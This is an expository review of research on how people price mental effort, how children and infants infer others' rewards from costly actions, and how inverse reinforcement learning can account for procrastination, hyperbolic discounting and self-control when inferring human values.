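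Suppose someone finds the 1-back for 98 cents and the 4-back for $2 equally appealing. They accept the 1-back at $1, then refuse it at 50 cents and again as the offer rises to 75, 88, 94 and 97 cents. The procedure ends at 98 cents, so this person would give up $1.02 to do the 1-back instead of the 4-back.

That was the average cost for the 25 younger adults, aged 18 to 30. For the 25 older adults, aged 63 to 88, it was $1.60. After allowing for accuracy and speed, each additional N-back level reduced the value of the $2 offer by about 26 cents for younger adults and 42 cents for older adults. Older adults were about as accurate on the 3-back as younger adults were on the 4-back, but they still demanded more to do it. A learner that estimated a task's cost from how well someone performs it would miss this difference. In both age groups, the amount people gave up to avoid the harder levels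 ranged from almost nothing to almost everything.

A second experiment, with 33 new participants, varied the pay. On average, participants valued a $5 offer for the 3-back at $3.07 and a $1 offer at 60 cents, so the same task cost them $1.93 in one case and 40 cents in the other. The cost was closer to a percentage of the offer, about 40%, than to a fixed amount like the one subtracted for each block walked in the café example. A learner that had fitted a fixed cost of 40 cents to the small offers would have valued the $5 offer at $4.60, about 50% more than participants did.

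Money is an imperfect measure of effort cost because people who value money less will give up more of it to avoid the same effort. Differences in income did not explain the gap between the age groups, but Westbrook and colleagues could not rule out that older adults valued the money less. Their procedure also never offered less money for a harder level than for the 1-back. Someone who found the 1-back boring and would have accepted less to do the 2-back would therefore appear to have an effort cost of zero when it was negative.

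### Which mental operations cost the most

Higher levels of the N-back make people remember more letters, but they make other demands too. In *Wagers for work*, Master, Curtis and Dayan (2024) tried to price these demands separately. Before each of 32 rounds, participants named a fair wage for a particular task, and a computer drew a random offer. If the offer was higher than the wage, they did the task and received the offer, and if it was lower, they did an easier task for less pay. The wage they named affected whether they did the task but not how much they received for it, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

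Participants asked for an average of 2.8 points to do the 2-back and 2.4 to do the 1-back. They also asked for 2.4 to watch for any letter that appeared three times in a row, although this task, like the 2-back, requires remembering two letters. The number of letters to remember therefore explained little of the difference in wages.

Master and colleagues then fitted models that treated each wage as a sum of costs for different mental operations. Replacing what was in memory with something new had the highest estimated cost, at 0.62. Resisting a misleading match, such as a letter in the 2-back that matched the previous letter instead of the one before that, had an estimated cost of 0.60, and keeping one more item in memory had a cost of only 0.20. For about three quarters of participants, the best model included only the cost of replacing the contents of memory.

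These operations tend to occur together, so it is uncertain how much people would give up to avoid each one. These estimates may also be too low, because only 100 of the 270 people who agreed to take part finished, and those who found the tasks most unpleasant were probably more likely to drop out. Still, the results suggest that a learner could easily count the wrong thing when estimating effort. If they carry over to ordinary software, a long list that stays the same may take less effort to use than a short one that keeps changing.

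The effort costs stayed constant for 98 of the 100 participants over a session of about 37 minutes. Master and colleagues note that fatigue may take longer to appear, so the costs could still change over a working day.

### Time, errors or control

Researchers disagree about why people tend to avoid demanding thought. Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues (2023), in *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, list several proposals. The mind may have a limited capacity that people are reluctant to use up, or hard thinking may consume energy or leave by-products in the brain. Hard thinking may also carry an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same attention. If so, people should be more reluctant to do the same task when something better is available, and less reluctant when there is nothing else to do.

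Researchers also disagree about whether people avoid a task because of the time it takes, the likelihood of making errors, or the demand for control, meaning deliberately directing one's attention, as when changing rules. Hard tasks usually involve more of all three, so researchers have tried to hold one constant while varying another.

Westbrook and colleagues and Master and colleagues both found that people wanted more money for a harder task even when it took the same time as an easier one, so time alone does not explain why people avoid effort. Kool and colleagues also designed a game in which avoiding effort took longer. Players had to either fill or empty a board of 88 squares, four at a time. The key that added pieces depended on the pieces' colour, which changed at random, so switching from filling to emptying meant reversing a rule. Sometimes the number of pieces suddenly jumped,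 so a player who had been filling the board could finish sooner by emptying it.

After such jumps, players kept to the slower goal 43% of the time. At the start of a game, when they had no earlier rule to abandon, they chose the slower goal only 34% of the time. The difference might have been due to habit, so Kool and colleagues paid another group for each game they finished. In that group the rates were 32% and 30%, which was not a reliable difference. Habit alone should not have disappeared when players were paid. Some people in the paid group earned 1 cent a game and others earned 10 cents, with no detectable difference between them.

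However, people may be avoiding perceived time rather than clock time. Janczyk, Feghhi and Rosenbaum (2021), in *What matters in making demand-based decisions*, describe earlier work in which people's estimates of how long tasks would take predicted their choices better than the actual times did. If a minute of hard thinking feels longer than a minute of easy thinking, keeping clock time equal does not rule out that people choose the easier task because it feels shorter.

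Janczyk and colleagues varied duration and difficulty separately. Participants could do arithmetic for 9, 18 or 27 seconds or carry a bucket along a walkway, and they picked whichever was easier. They chose the bucket more often when the arithmetic lasted longer and less often when the bucket contained 3.2 kg of gravel. They avoided multiplication no more than addition, but they made similar numbers of errors on both, so multiplication may not have been much harder. In a second experiment, participants chose the bucket more often when they had more numbers to add. Duration and difficulty therefore both mattered, and people could weigh mental effort against physical effort. A single underlying quantity was enough to explain their choices, but it could be effort, felt time or something else.

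*Anticipating cognitive effort* provides some of the evidence that people expect work to be more effortful when they expect to make more errors. Participants compared a small amount of error-prone work with a large amount of easy work. In experiments that compared different groups of people, they expected the error-prone work to be more effortful even though it would take less time. When the same people made all the judgements, expected errors and expected time predicted expected effort about equally well.

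Actual errors seem to matter less. In Kool and colleagues' subtraction experiment, people favoured the easier problems 62% of the time before making their first error in a run. Errors also explained almost none of the wages in Master and colleagues' study. But people may avoid a task because they expect to make mistakes, even if they then make few, and Master and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

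The dispute matters for an assistant that tries to save people effort. When people put off a form, the assistant could fill it in faster, catch mistakes in it, or let them finish one task before starting another. A designer can't tell from the delay alone which of these would help most.

Avoided effort can also affect how people rate outcomes. In *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* (2023), Gheza, Kool and Pourtois had people gamble for a few cents, knowing that if they lost they would have to do arithmetic. People knew beforehand whether the arithmetic would be easy or hard, and both versions took about the same time. They rated the same win more positively when it spared them the hard version. A learner that used these ratings to measure how much people valued the prize would overestimate it.

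### What hurry does to a choice

Deciding takes effort too. In *Demand avoidance in value-based choice under risk* (2026), da Silva Castanheira and Otto had people choose between gambles. In the easy pairs, one gamble had a clearly higher average payoff (in one example, about $301 compared with $243). In the hard pairs, the averages were almost identical (such as $338.20 and $338.65). People rated how demanding the pairs were on a seven-point scale, giving the hard pairs 3.9 and the easy pairs 2.1. When 76 people could choose which kind of pair to face, half of them chose the hard kind no more than 27% of the time.

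The usual softmax model treats comparing options as effortless, so it can't represent a preference for avoiding close comparisons. Someone with this preference may put off the decision or use a rule that makes it easier. Time pressure is another reason to use such a rule.

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), Payne, Bettman and Johnson recorded which pieces of information people looked at while choosing among gambles, and in what order. Under moderate time pressure, people mostly worked faster and looked at less information. Under severe pressure, they also changed their method and compared the options on one attribute at a time instead of assessing each option as a whole. This change was often sensible, since in computer simulations several simple rules led to better choices than careful weighing cut short by the deadline. Payne, Bettman and Luce found similar changes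 in *When Time Is Money* (1996), where people had no deadline but the reward shrank as they deliberated.

These changes mean that hurry does more than add noise to a person's choices. Suppose someone values flat A's lower rent at 1 and flat B's being quieter and closer to work at 3. B is better by 2, so with softmax choice at temperature 1 they pick it 88% of the time when calm. If hurry only made their choices more random, by raising the temperature to 4, they would pick B 62% of the time. More randomness would bring this closer to 50%, but never below it. If hurry instead makes them compare only the rents, still at temperature 1, they pick A 73% of the time.

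A learner that ignores the hurry will estimate from the 73% that A is worth 1 more than B. One that allows for the hurry by assuming a temperature of 4 does worse. If choices are that noisy, only a strong preference could produce a 73% split, so it estimates that A is worth 4 more. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong temperature leaves the ranking intact does not help, because it assumes that the person still takes everything they value into account.

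To interpret hurried choices, a learner needs to know which attributes the person considered, or to see the same person choose between similar options without time pressure. Da Silva Castanheira and Otto cite several studies in which time pressure also strengthened framing effects, which are changes in people's choices when the same outcomes are described differently. A hurried choice may therefore reflect how the options were presented as much as what the person wanted.

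### When people choose the harder task

People sometimes choose the activity that takes more effort, such as doing crosswords or playing chess when they could be watching television. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola called this the effort paradox in 2018. They argued that effort is costly but can also add value. For example, people value furniture more because they assembled it themselves.

Kool and colleagues do not think this refutes their account. They compare someone who does crosswords to a weightlifter, for whom other rewards, such as a sense of competence, outweigh the cost of effort. Their experiments kept such rewards small, and people avoided effort. An assistant often does not need to know which account is right, because filling in the crossword would spoil it for the person on either one. The difference matters only when the assistant could remove the effort and keep the other reward.

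Too little effort can also be unpleasant. In *Subjective (dis)utility of effort* (2020), Ackerman, Tatel and Lyndgaard asked 77 students what hourly pay they would want for doing each of 125 tasks for four hours. On average, the students preferred tasks that required moderate mental effort to tasks that required very little or a great deal, though they differed widely in which tasks they disliked. If this pattern holds for a user, an assistant that takes over all the thinking could leave them with work they like less.

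The Need for Cognition scale is a questionnaire that measures how much people enjoy demanding thought. In Gheza and colleagues' study, people who scored high on it felt less relief when they escaped hard arithmetic, and in Westbrook and colleagues' study, they gave up less money to avoid the N-back. But the scale predicts behavior only weakly. Mækelæ and colleagues combined six studies with 663 people and found a correlation of only 0.17 between the scale and effort discounting, and no reliable correlation with choices in the demand selection task. Da Silva Castanheira and Otto found that it did not predict who avoided difficult gambles.

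Mækelæ and colleagues found that effort discounting, the demand selection task and a set of reasoning problems were almost uncorrelated with one another. Someone who avoids changing rules may be willing to do the N-back. If there is a general dislike of mental effort, these tasks do not measure it well, and a learner's estimate of how much a person dislikes effort in one task may be misleading if it is based on their behaviour in another.

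*The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* (2024), which took account of each person's skill, provides some of the clearest recent evidence against a general aversion to effort. Participants told images apart in the first experiment and intercepted moving targets in the second. As a group, they were largely indifferent between the easier and harder versions of these tasks, but some individuals preferred the easier version and others the harder one. The two versions were fairly close in difficulty, which may explain the group's indifference but not why individual preferences went in opposite directions.

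People may choose the harder option for reasons other than liking it. Patzelt and colleagues found that people with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts avoided the harder option less than others did. These people may have preferred the effort, but they may also have had trouble judging which option was easier or keeping both in mind.

Willingness to make an effort can change within seconds. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* (2021), Dreisbach and Jurczyk let students switch between an easy letter task and a harder task of spotting prime numbers. Before each round, a signal showed whether good performance would earn a high or low reward. The reward was the same for both tasks, so students had no financial reason to pick the harder one, but they switched to it more often when the reward had just gone up than when it had stayed high.

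### Why a fixed fee for effort fails

The simplest way for a learner to allow for effort is to estimate an average penalty and apply it to everyone. In Patzelt and colleagues' task, both options led to the same kinds of question and the same pay, so they did not differ in value. People chose the easier option 65% of the time on average. At temperature 1, this gives log-odds of 0.62 in its favour, so the learner would set the penalty for the harder option's extra rule changes at 0.62. It would then attribute whatever the penalty did not explain to the person's preferences.

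| Person | Choice of the easier option | Log-odds | Extra value the learner wrongly gives the easier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 47% | −0.12 | −0.74 |
| Average | 65% | 0.62 | 0 |
| One standard deviation above average | 83% | 1.59 | 0.97 |

The learner would conclude that the first person likes something in the harder option and the third likes something in the easier one, although both options contain the same things. Some of the spread probably reflects chance and liking for a particular pattern or position, so the true costs may differ less than the table implies. A fixed effort cost would also be wrong because the cost of the same task grew with the pay in Westbrook and colleagues' experiment, and people's willingness to take on a harder task changed from moment to moment in Dreisbach and Jurczyk's experiment.

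A better learner would start from a range of possible effort costs, including negative ones, and narrow it separately for each person and kind of task. *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making* (2025) describes two opposite models that could serve as a starting point. In one, a person prefers the options they perform best on, and in the other, the options they find most challenging. The learner could keep both models open until the person's choices favoured one.

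If those choices leave it unclear whether someone enjoys the work or only needs the result, an assistant can offer to do the task, an option like the ride in the three-state example. Someone who regularly declines may want to make the effort themselves, but they may also distrust the assistant's work or not want to have to check it.

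## Laboratory experiments on how people tell cost from value in others

People also infer what others want from their actions, and they usually allow for how hard those actions were. Someone who hears that a friend crossed town in the rain for a bowl of soup will think the friend loves that soup, but would conclude much less if the restaurant were next door. Psychologists have studied these judgements in adults, children and infants, mostly using cartoons or puppets that face visible obstacles. Behaviour alone cannot separate liking from convenience, so human observers must be adding something to what they see, and a machine could perhaps add the same thing.

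### Reward minus cost

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, propose that people explain one another's behaviour with a simple theory, which they begin to use in infancy. They assume that others choose the action with the highest utility, meaning the reward it leads to minus the cost of getting there:

U(A,S) = R(S) − C(A)

Here A is an action, S is the situation it leads to, R is the reward and C is the cost. An observer who knows the rewards and costs can use the formula to predict what someone will do. In an example from *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), a character can approach a triangle, with a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, or a square, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 2. The triangle has a utility of 2 and the square −1, so the observer expects the character to go to the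 triangle.

An observer who sees only the action can work backwards using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs in the light of evidence:

P(R,C|A) ∝ P(A|R,C) × P(R,C)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The left-hand side is the probability of a particular reward and cost, given the action. It depends on how likely a person with that reward and cost would be to take the action, and on how likely the observer thought that combination was beforehand. The observer therefore updates their estimates of reward and cost together.

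*I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2014) describes a girl called Sally who jumps over a wall to get a cookie. She may love cookies, or the wall may be so easy for her that a mediocre cookie is worth the jump. Suppose the cookie is worth either 2 or 6 to her and the jump costs her either 1 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely at first. She chooses between jumping and staying where she is, which has a utility of 0, by softmax at temperature 1.

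| Explanation | Utility of jumping | Chance that she jumps | Probability once she has jumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie worth 2, jump costs 1 | 1 | 73% | 26.8% |
| Cookie worth 2, jump costs 4 | −2 | 12% | 4.4% |
| Cookie worth 6, jump costs 1 | 5 | 99% | 36.5% |
| Cookie worth 6, jump costs 4 | 2 | 88% | 32.3% |

The probability that the cookie is worth 6 to her rises from 50% to 69%, and the probability that the jump costs her 4 falls from 50% to 37%. The observer still can't tell whether Sally loves cookies or just jumps well. An observer who already knew that the jump cost her 4 would put the probability that the cookie is worth 6 at 88%. One who knew that it cost her 1 would put it at only 58%, because she would probably make such an easy jump whether the cookie was worth 6 or less.

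Sally might instead enjoy jumping and not care about cookies. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and look for other explanations only when this one fails. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner needs extra assumptions of this kind, and it could adopt the same default. But the naïve utility calculus describes how people think others choose, which may differ from how others actually choose. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compare the theory to intuitive physics, which is too simple to be correct but good enough for everyday life.

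### What ten-month-olds expect

Liu and colleagues tested whether infants reason in this way before they can talk. In their first experiment, 24 ten-month-olds watched a cartoon circle respond to calls from a square and a triangle. Each time, a barrier fell in its path. For the square, the circle jumped a low barrier but turned back at a medium one. For the triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back at a high one. It reached each shape equally often and made the same pleased sound before every jump, so only the height of the barriers gave away which shape it valued more. (For some infants, the square and triangle swapped roles.)

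Refusals are as informative as jumps because they set an upper limit on what a goal is worth to a character. A jump sets only a lower limit, since a character that jumps a low barrier might have jumped a high one too. The circle turned back at the medium barrier when the goal was the square, so the square was worth less to it than a medium jump. The triangle was worth more than that jump.

The infants then saw the circle between the two shapes on level ground, with no barriers, and it went to one of them. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, and they looked longer when the circle chose the square. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ramps and with gaps in the floor. *What's worth the effort*, an earlier conference paper by Liu, Ullman and colleagues, gives the sizes of the barriers and ramps.

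| Obstacles | Infants | Looking time when the agent chose the less valued goal | Looking time when it chose the more valued goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers 1, 6 and 10 units high | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps at about 12, 39 and 64 degrees | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Narrow, medium and wide gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The infants could not have relied on one visible feature throughout, because the ramps were all the same length, the jumps over the gaps all reached the same height, and all the jumps within an experiment took the same time. Liu reports that the researchers also tried simpler models of what infants do. One measured cost by path length, another measured reward by how often the agent chose a goal, and a third kept cost and reward separate instead of combining them in one utility. Each failed to explain some of the findings from this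 study or earlier ones, while the full model explained them all.

The ramp experiment is the weakest evidence. In the conference paper's analysis, infants who first saw the agent choose the less valued goal looked longer at that choice than at the other (28.7 seconds, compared with 20.0). Infants who saw the choices in the opposite order looked at each for about 35 seconds. The experiment with gaps is more convincing because Liu and colleagues registered their prediction in advance and it held.

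It is less certain that the infants in that experiment were thinking about effort. Before the cartoon, they saw a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter, so they may have thought of a wide gap as dangerous. *Look before you leap* reports that adults do count danger as a cost, expecting others to dislike deep trenches and to weigh danger against reward. A learner that sees someone avoid a wide gap can infer that crossing it is costly to them without knowing whether the cost is effort or danger. The distinction matters if the learner plans to help, because a safety rail would reduce the danger but not the effort.

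Infants can judge how much effort it takes to jump barriers or climb ramps even though they can't do either themselves. Liu describes earlier experiments in which six-month-olds who had watched a character leap over tall barriers looked longer when it jumped much higher than needed over a low one. The infants may have learned about effort from watching others or from movements they could make, such as lifting their arms. Either way, an observer can have a useful estimate of how hard an action is without having done it.

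### Preferences and abilities

Older children can say which option they think someone prefers. In one of the 2014 experiments by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 16 five- and six-year-olds watched the puppet Ernie choose between a banana and a slice of watermelon. He chose the banana when both were on a box 30 cm high, but the watermelon when the banana was on a 62 cm box and the watermelon was on the lower one. Ernie had picked each fruit once, but 12 of the 16 children said he preferred the banana. In a control version, the fruit lay on the table beside the boxes, so he never had to climb. Only 7 of 16 children named the fruit he had chosen when both were in the same place.

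These children solved the two-café problem as theory recommends, by relying on the choice in which the costs were equal. In another experiment they did the reverse, inferring a cost from known preferences. They learned that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, while another puppet, Grover, liked both equally. Both puppets took the cookie when both treats were on the low box, and both took the cracker when the cookie was on the high box. When asked which puppet could not climb, 12 of 16 children picked Cookie Monster. Grover had no reason to climb for a cookie, but Cookie Monster did, so his staying down suggested that he could not climb. In a version with clovers and daisies, where Grover had the strong preference, 13 of 16 picked Grover.

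Neither puppet had tried the high box, so a learner that looked only at behaviour would have treated the two as identical. The children knew what each puppet liked, so they could tell an option that a puppet did not want from one that was missing from its choice set.

Children can also set up a choice that shows what someone is able to do. When the experimenter asked 16 children to put one treat on each box to find out whether a puppet could climb, 14 put its favourite on the high box. The other arrangement would not have tested climbing, because the puppet would take its favourite from the low box whether or not it could climb. Amin and Singh's learner likewise chose mazes in which the agent's behaviour would be informative.

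The experimenters told the children that the tall box was hard for Ernie and made him tired, had him climb it slowly and out of breath, and corrected the five children who had first thought the short box would be harder. The experiments therefore test whether children can combine a known cost with a choice, not whether they can discover the cost themselves.

### Refusing to help

The same reasoning affects how young children judge character. A 2016 article by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describes experiments from *Not So Innocent* in which two-year-olds watched two puppets make a toy play music. One puppet succeeded on the first try and the other needed several. The toddlers preferred to play with the more competent puppet and judged it nicer. When both puppets then refused to help a parent work the toy, the toddlers still preferred to play with the competent puppet but judged the less competent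 one nicer.

Suppose that working the toy takes the competent puppet 1 unit of effort and the other puppet 4, and both refuse to help. The competent puppet's refusal shows that helping is worth less than 1 unit of effort to it. The other puppet's refusal shows only that helping is worth less than 4, so it may still care a good deal about the parent. The designer of an assistant faces a similar question when users don't correct the assistant's mistakes. If a correction takes one click, their silence is fair evidence that they don't mind the mistake, but it is much weaker evidence if they have to search through three menus.

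### What someone knows

People act on the rewards and costs they expect, which may differ from those they get. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe experiments in which two puppets each chose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and one of them then said "yuck". Four-year-olds could tell that this puppet was the one that had never seen the fruits before. A learner that took this puppet's choice as evidence that it liked rambutans would have been wrong.

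Gathering information takes effort too. In *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 adults an explorer who decided whether to collect a map before searching an island for treasure. The adults judged how much the explorer already knew and how much the explorer expected the map to reveal. An explorer who ignores a map within reach probably knows where the treasure is or thinks the map is useless, but one who ignores a map on the far side of the island may know nothing and think it too far to fetch. An explorer who already knows where the treasure is may still check a map that is close by.

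These judgements had a correlation of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.93) with the predictions of a model in which the explorer weighs the information gained against the trouble of getting it. The result suggests a more careful way to interpret someone who takes the first search result without opening the others. They may have known what they wanted, or found comparing the results too much trouble.

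How people interpret a sacrifice also depends on what the person making it knows. In experiments by Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), reported in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, adults saw someone choose snacks first and leave the rest for another person. Their judgements of how much the chooser cared about the other person depended on what the chooser knew about that person's tastes. Models that ignored this knowledge could not explain these judgements.

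Davis and colleagues had to change their model to match people's intuitions. When a chooser doesn't know another person's tastes, people think it more considerate to leave that person one snack of each kind than two of the same kind. The original model added up the snacks' expected values, so if each snack was worth 1, both choices left 2 and were rated equally considerate. The researchers then assumed that a second snack of the same kind is worth less than the first. If it is worth half as much, two of a kind are worth 1.5, while one of each is still worth 2. A learner using the original model would have missed the chooser's kindness because it combined rewards incorrectly, even with exact information about what the chooser had given up.

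### How well the model matches adults

Earlier models of how people understand behaviour inferred only a person's goal. *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions* (2015) reports that a model that also inferred how costly and rewarding a person found their actions matched adults' judgements better. *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding* (2020) extends this to scenes with several objects and episodes of action. The model separates what a person desires from the goal they pursue at a given moment, and closely predicts the costs and rewards people attribute to others.

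These results measure whether people agree with a model, not whether they are right. A cartoon explorer has no preferences beyond those the experimenter had in mind, so researchers cannot check an observer's answer against the explorer's real preferences. If people and the model share a mistaken assumption about how others choose, the correlation between them will still be high. To test accuracy, researchers would need to ask observers about real people whose costs and preferences had been measured separately.

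### Effort that an observer can't see

In all these scenes, the obstacles are visible and most observers would agree on which is harder. Even infants can then infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they make to reach it. But a mentally demanding choice can look the same from outside as an easy one. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants weigh the effort of planning against reward as they weigh physical effort.

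An adult watching Kool and colleagues' card experiment would have the same difficulty. After seeing someone repeatedly choose one of two decks that were equally easy to reach, the adult might decide that the person liked that deck's colour or position.

Someone who gives up halfway through a grant application can mislead an observer in the same way. Suppose the grant is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6 to them, and they choose between finishing the form and dropping it using a softmax at temperature 1. An observer who thinks the effort cost of finishing is only 1 will be 98% sure that the grant is worth just 2 to them. If the cost is really 7, the observer should be only 58% sure. The observer reasoned correctly from the wrong cost, and would be wrong to conclude that this person has no use for help with the form.

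An observer doesn't have to see the effort if they have a good estimate of it. This estimate enters the formula through P(R,C). The experimenters gave children such an estimate by telling them that the tall box made Ernie tired. For mental work, someone has to measure the effort first. For example, a designer could find out how much people who have to complete a form would pay someone else to fill it in.

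## Simulations and game records with learners that allow for limited thinking

An observer who underestimates how hard a choice was will attribute the result to the person's values. A learner can guard against this by modeling people's limits, such as impatience, a short planning horizon or a poor memory, and inferring those limits and the values together. Researchers have tried this on simulated people, whose true values they know, and on records of real people playing games. Most of these researchers tested how well the learner predicted people's moves, which is a weaker test than whether it inferred their values correctly.

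### A task left to the last day

One simulation of procrastination shows what goes wrong when a learner has no such model. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work or wait. Working brings an immediate penalty of 1 for tedium and a later reward, R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer earn the reward. The learner knows the penalty and has to infer R, which represents how much she cares about finishing.

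A standard learner models Alice as planning well, apart from some softmax randomness of unknown size. A good planner does the task on the first day if R is above 1, because waiting only shrinks the reward, and never does it if R is below 1. Each day Alice waits is therefore evidence that she doesn't care, and after six days the learner assigns a very high probability to R being below 1, but she does the task on day nine.

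At that point the learner's estimate of R returns almost to where it was before day one. If Alice's choices involved little randomness, eight days of waiting followed by a day of work would be almost impossible whatever R was, because she would have started sooner if she cared and never started if she didn't. The learner therefore infers that she acts more or less at random. If she tossed a coin every morning, this record would have a probability of 1 in 512 for every possible R, so it would not help the learner tell which R is true.

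Another learner in the simulation allows for the possibility that Alice is a hyperbolic discounter, who divides any reward or cost t days away by 1 + kt, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a reward tomorrow counts half as much as the same reward today, and one in two days counts a third as much. The drop is steep at first and then levels off, so tedium today seems much worse to her than the same tedium tomorrow.

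Suppose k is 1, R is 2.6, and the reward arrives the day after the work. Doing the task today is worth −1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30 to Alice, and doing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37. She waits, and the next morning she faces the same comparison. On day nine she can't put it off any longer, so she works, because 0.30 is more than the zero she would get from not doing the task.

The learner that allowed for discounting never became confident that Alice didn't care. An assistant relying on the standard learner, by contrast, might have stopped reminding her by day six. But after six days of waiting, the evidence only justifies being uncertain whether she cared, since someone who really didn't care would have done the same.

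Even the finish on day nine is consistent with many combinations of R and k. If the reward arrives a day after the work, a person with impatience k waits until the last day and then works for any R between 1 + k and 1 + 2k.

| Impatience (k) | Values of finishing that fit the record |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 4 to 7 |

Alice may care a little about finishing the task and be slightly impatient, or care a great deal and be very impatient. The simulation also made the problem easier by fixing the tedium at 1. If the tedium and the value of finishing both doubled, she would still put the task off until day nine.

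### Impatience or low value

Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. Only exponential discounting guarantees that a plan that looks best today will still look best tomorrow. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show how a hyperbolic discounter can change their mind. Suppose joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits 30, each one step after the last. With k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining is better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

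How people handle this depends on how well they know themselves. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person joins, fully expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never joins. Alice was naive. Had she been sophisticated, with the same R and k, she would have finished on day three, because she would have foreseen that passing it up meant waiting until day six. Waiting three days is worth only 0.27 to her, compared with 0.30 for working at once.

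Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that knows exactly how a person discounts future rewards, and watches them forever, may still be unable to tell what they would do if they were more patient. For example, one naive person joins a gym because they want to be fit, while another likes being a member, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from its results. Both could join and never go, but only the first would exercise with enough patience.

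| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the results | 30 | 0 |
| Worth of joining, judged at the desk | 1 | 1 |
| Worth of exercising, judged at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Worth of exercising, judged without discounting | 14 | −1 |

Both people face the same numbers at the desk and at the gym, so they make the same choices with the same probabilities. An assistant meant to serve their more patient judgement should push one of them to exercise and leave the other alone, but it could not tell from their records which was which. This is potential shaping again, adapted to the way the person discounts. Skalse and Abate show that every reward function has such a counterpart in almost any task with a fixed end, unless the person already discounts the next step as the patient standard would. The result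 also covers people who ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

Economists have looked for extra evidence that could separate the two. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe impatience with two numbers. An ordinary discount factor, δ, applies to each period of delay, and a present-bias factor, b, further reduces the value of all future payoffs. They prove that for any assumed b and δ, some set of payoffs fits the observed choices perfectly, so impatience cannot be inferred from choices alone.

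Their remedy is to compare situations where the immediate payoff is the same but the future differs. For example, two shoppers may see the same price for coffee today, but only one expects it to rise next week. If only that shopper stocks up, the difference shows how much the future matters to them. Two comparisons of this kind usually narrow b and δ to a limited number of pairs. But Abbring and colleagues found that such data determine the product of b and δ well and the separate values poorly. A person with b = 0.6 and δ = 0.95 and a person with b = 0.95 and δ = 0.6 both value the next period at 0.57 of the present. The first person struggles mainly with immediate temptations and may welcome help in sticking to a plan, while the second cares less about the future at every distance and may resent such help.

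Abbring and colleagues think reversals would be better evidence. In an example from the economist Richard Thaler, people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Another sign is being willing to give up options in advance, as when someone locks away savings. An Alice who didn't care about her paper would have no reason to ask for an earlier deadline. But a naive Alice wouldn't ask for one either, because she expects to work tomorrow, so a learner can conclude little when a user never asks.

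### Donuts and kale

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) explains the same reversals as a conflict between two mental processes, a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Each has its own reward function, and System 2 can override System 1 only at a self-control cost proportional to the System 1 reward that the person gives up.

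Suppose a dieter can have a donut or a kale smoothie. The donut gives System 1 a reward of 1 and System 2 a reward of −1, and the smoothie gives them 0 and 1. Each unit of System 1 reward given up subtracts c from an option's value, so the smoothie is worth 1 − c and the donut −1. The dieter therefore picks the smoothie only if c is no more than 2. Choosing ahead of time makes self-control easier because System 1 discounts the future more steeply. With the discount factors in Peysakhovich's simulation, 0.6 for System 1 and 0.99 for System 2, the limit on c rises to 3.3 for a snack one step away and 5.4 for a snack two steps away. The simulation set c at 5, so the formula implies that the dieter gives in to a donut one step away but can turn down a donut two steps away.

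Peysakhovich placed simulated people on a grid with a donut and a smoothie. Those who started in the corner walked around the donut to reach the smoothie, but those who started close to the donut ate it. A standard learner received 50 walks from every starting square, along with the true discount factors. It inferred that people like donuts, because it had no other way to explain why those who started nearby ate them. An assistant using this learned reward would give a person a donut rather than nothing. A learner with the correct two-system model inferred that only System 1 favoured donuts.

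The learner's model of self-control had to be correct in some detail. In one version, which Peysakhovich calls naive, the cost of self-control is calculated as if System 1 will choose every later step. Even walking past the donut then takes self-control, so people keep well away from it. In the sophisticated version, the calculation allows for the person's later restraint, and people pass one square from the donut. A learner that assumed the naive version went wrong when it watched sophisticated people, just as the standard learner had. Assuming the sophisticated version when watching naive people did less harm, and that learner still ranked the snacks correctly. It is an open question which version is closer to real people.

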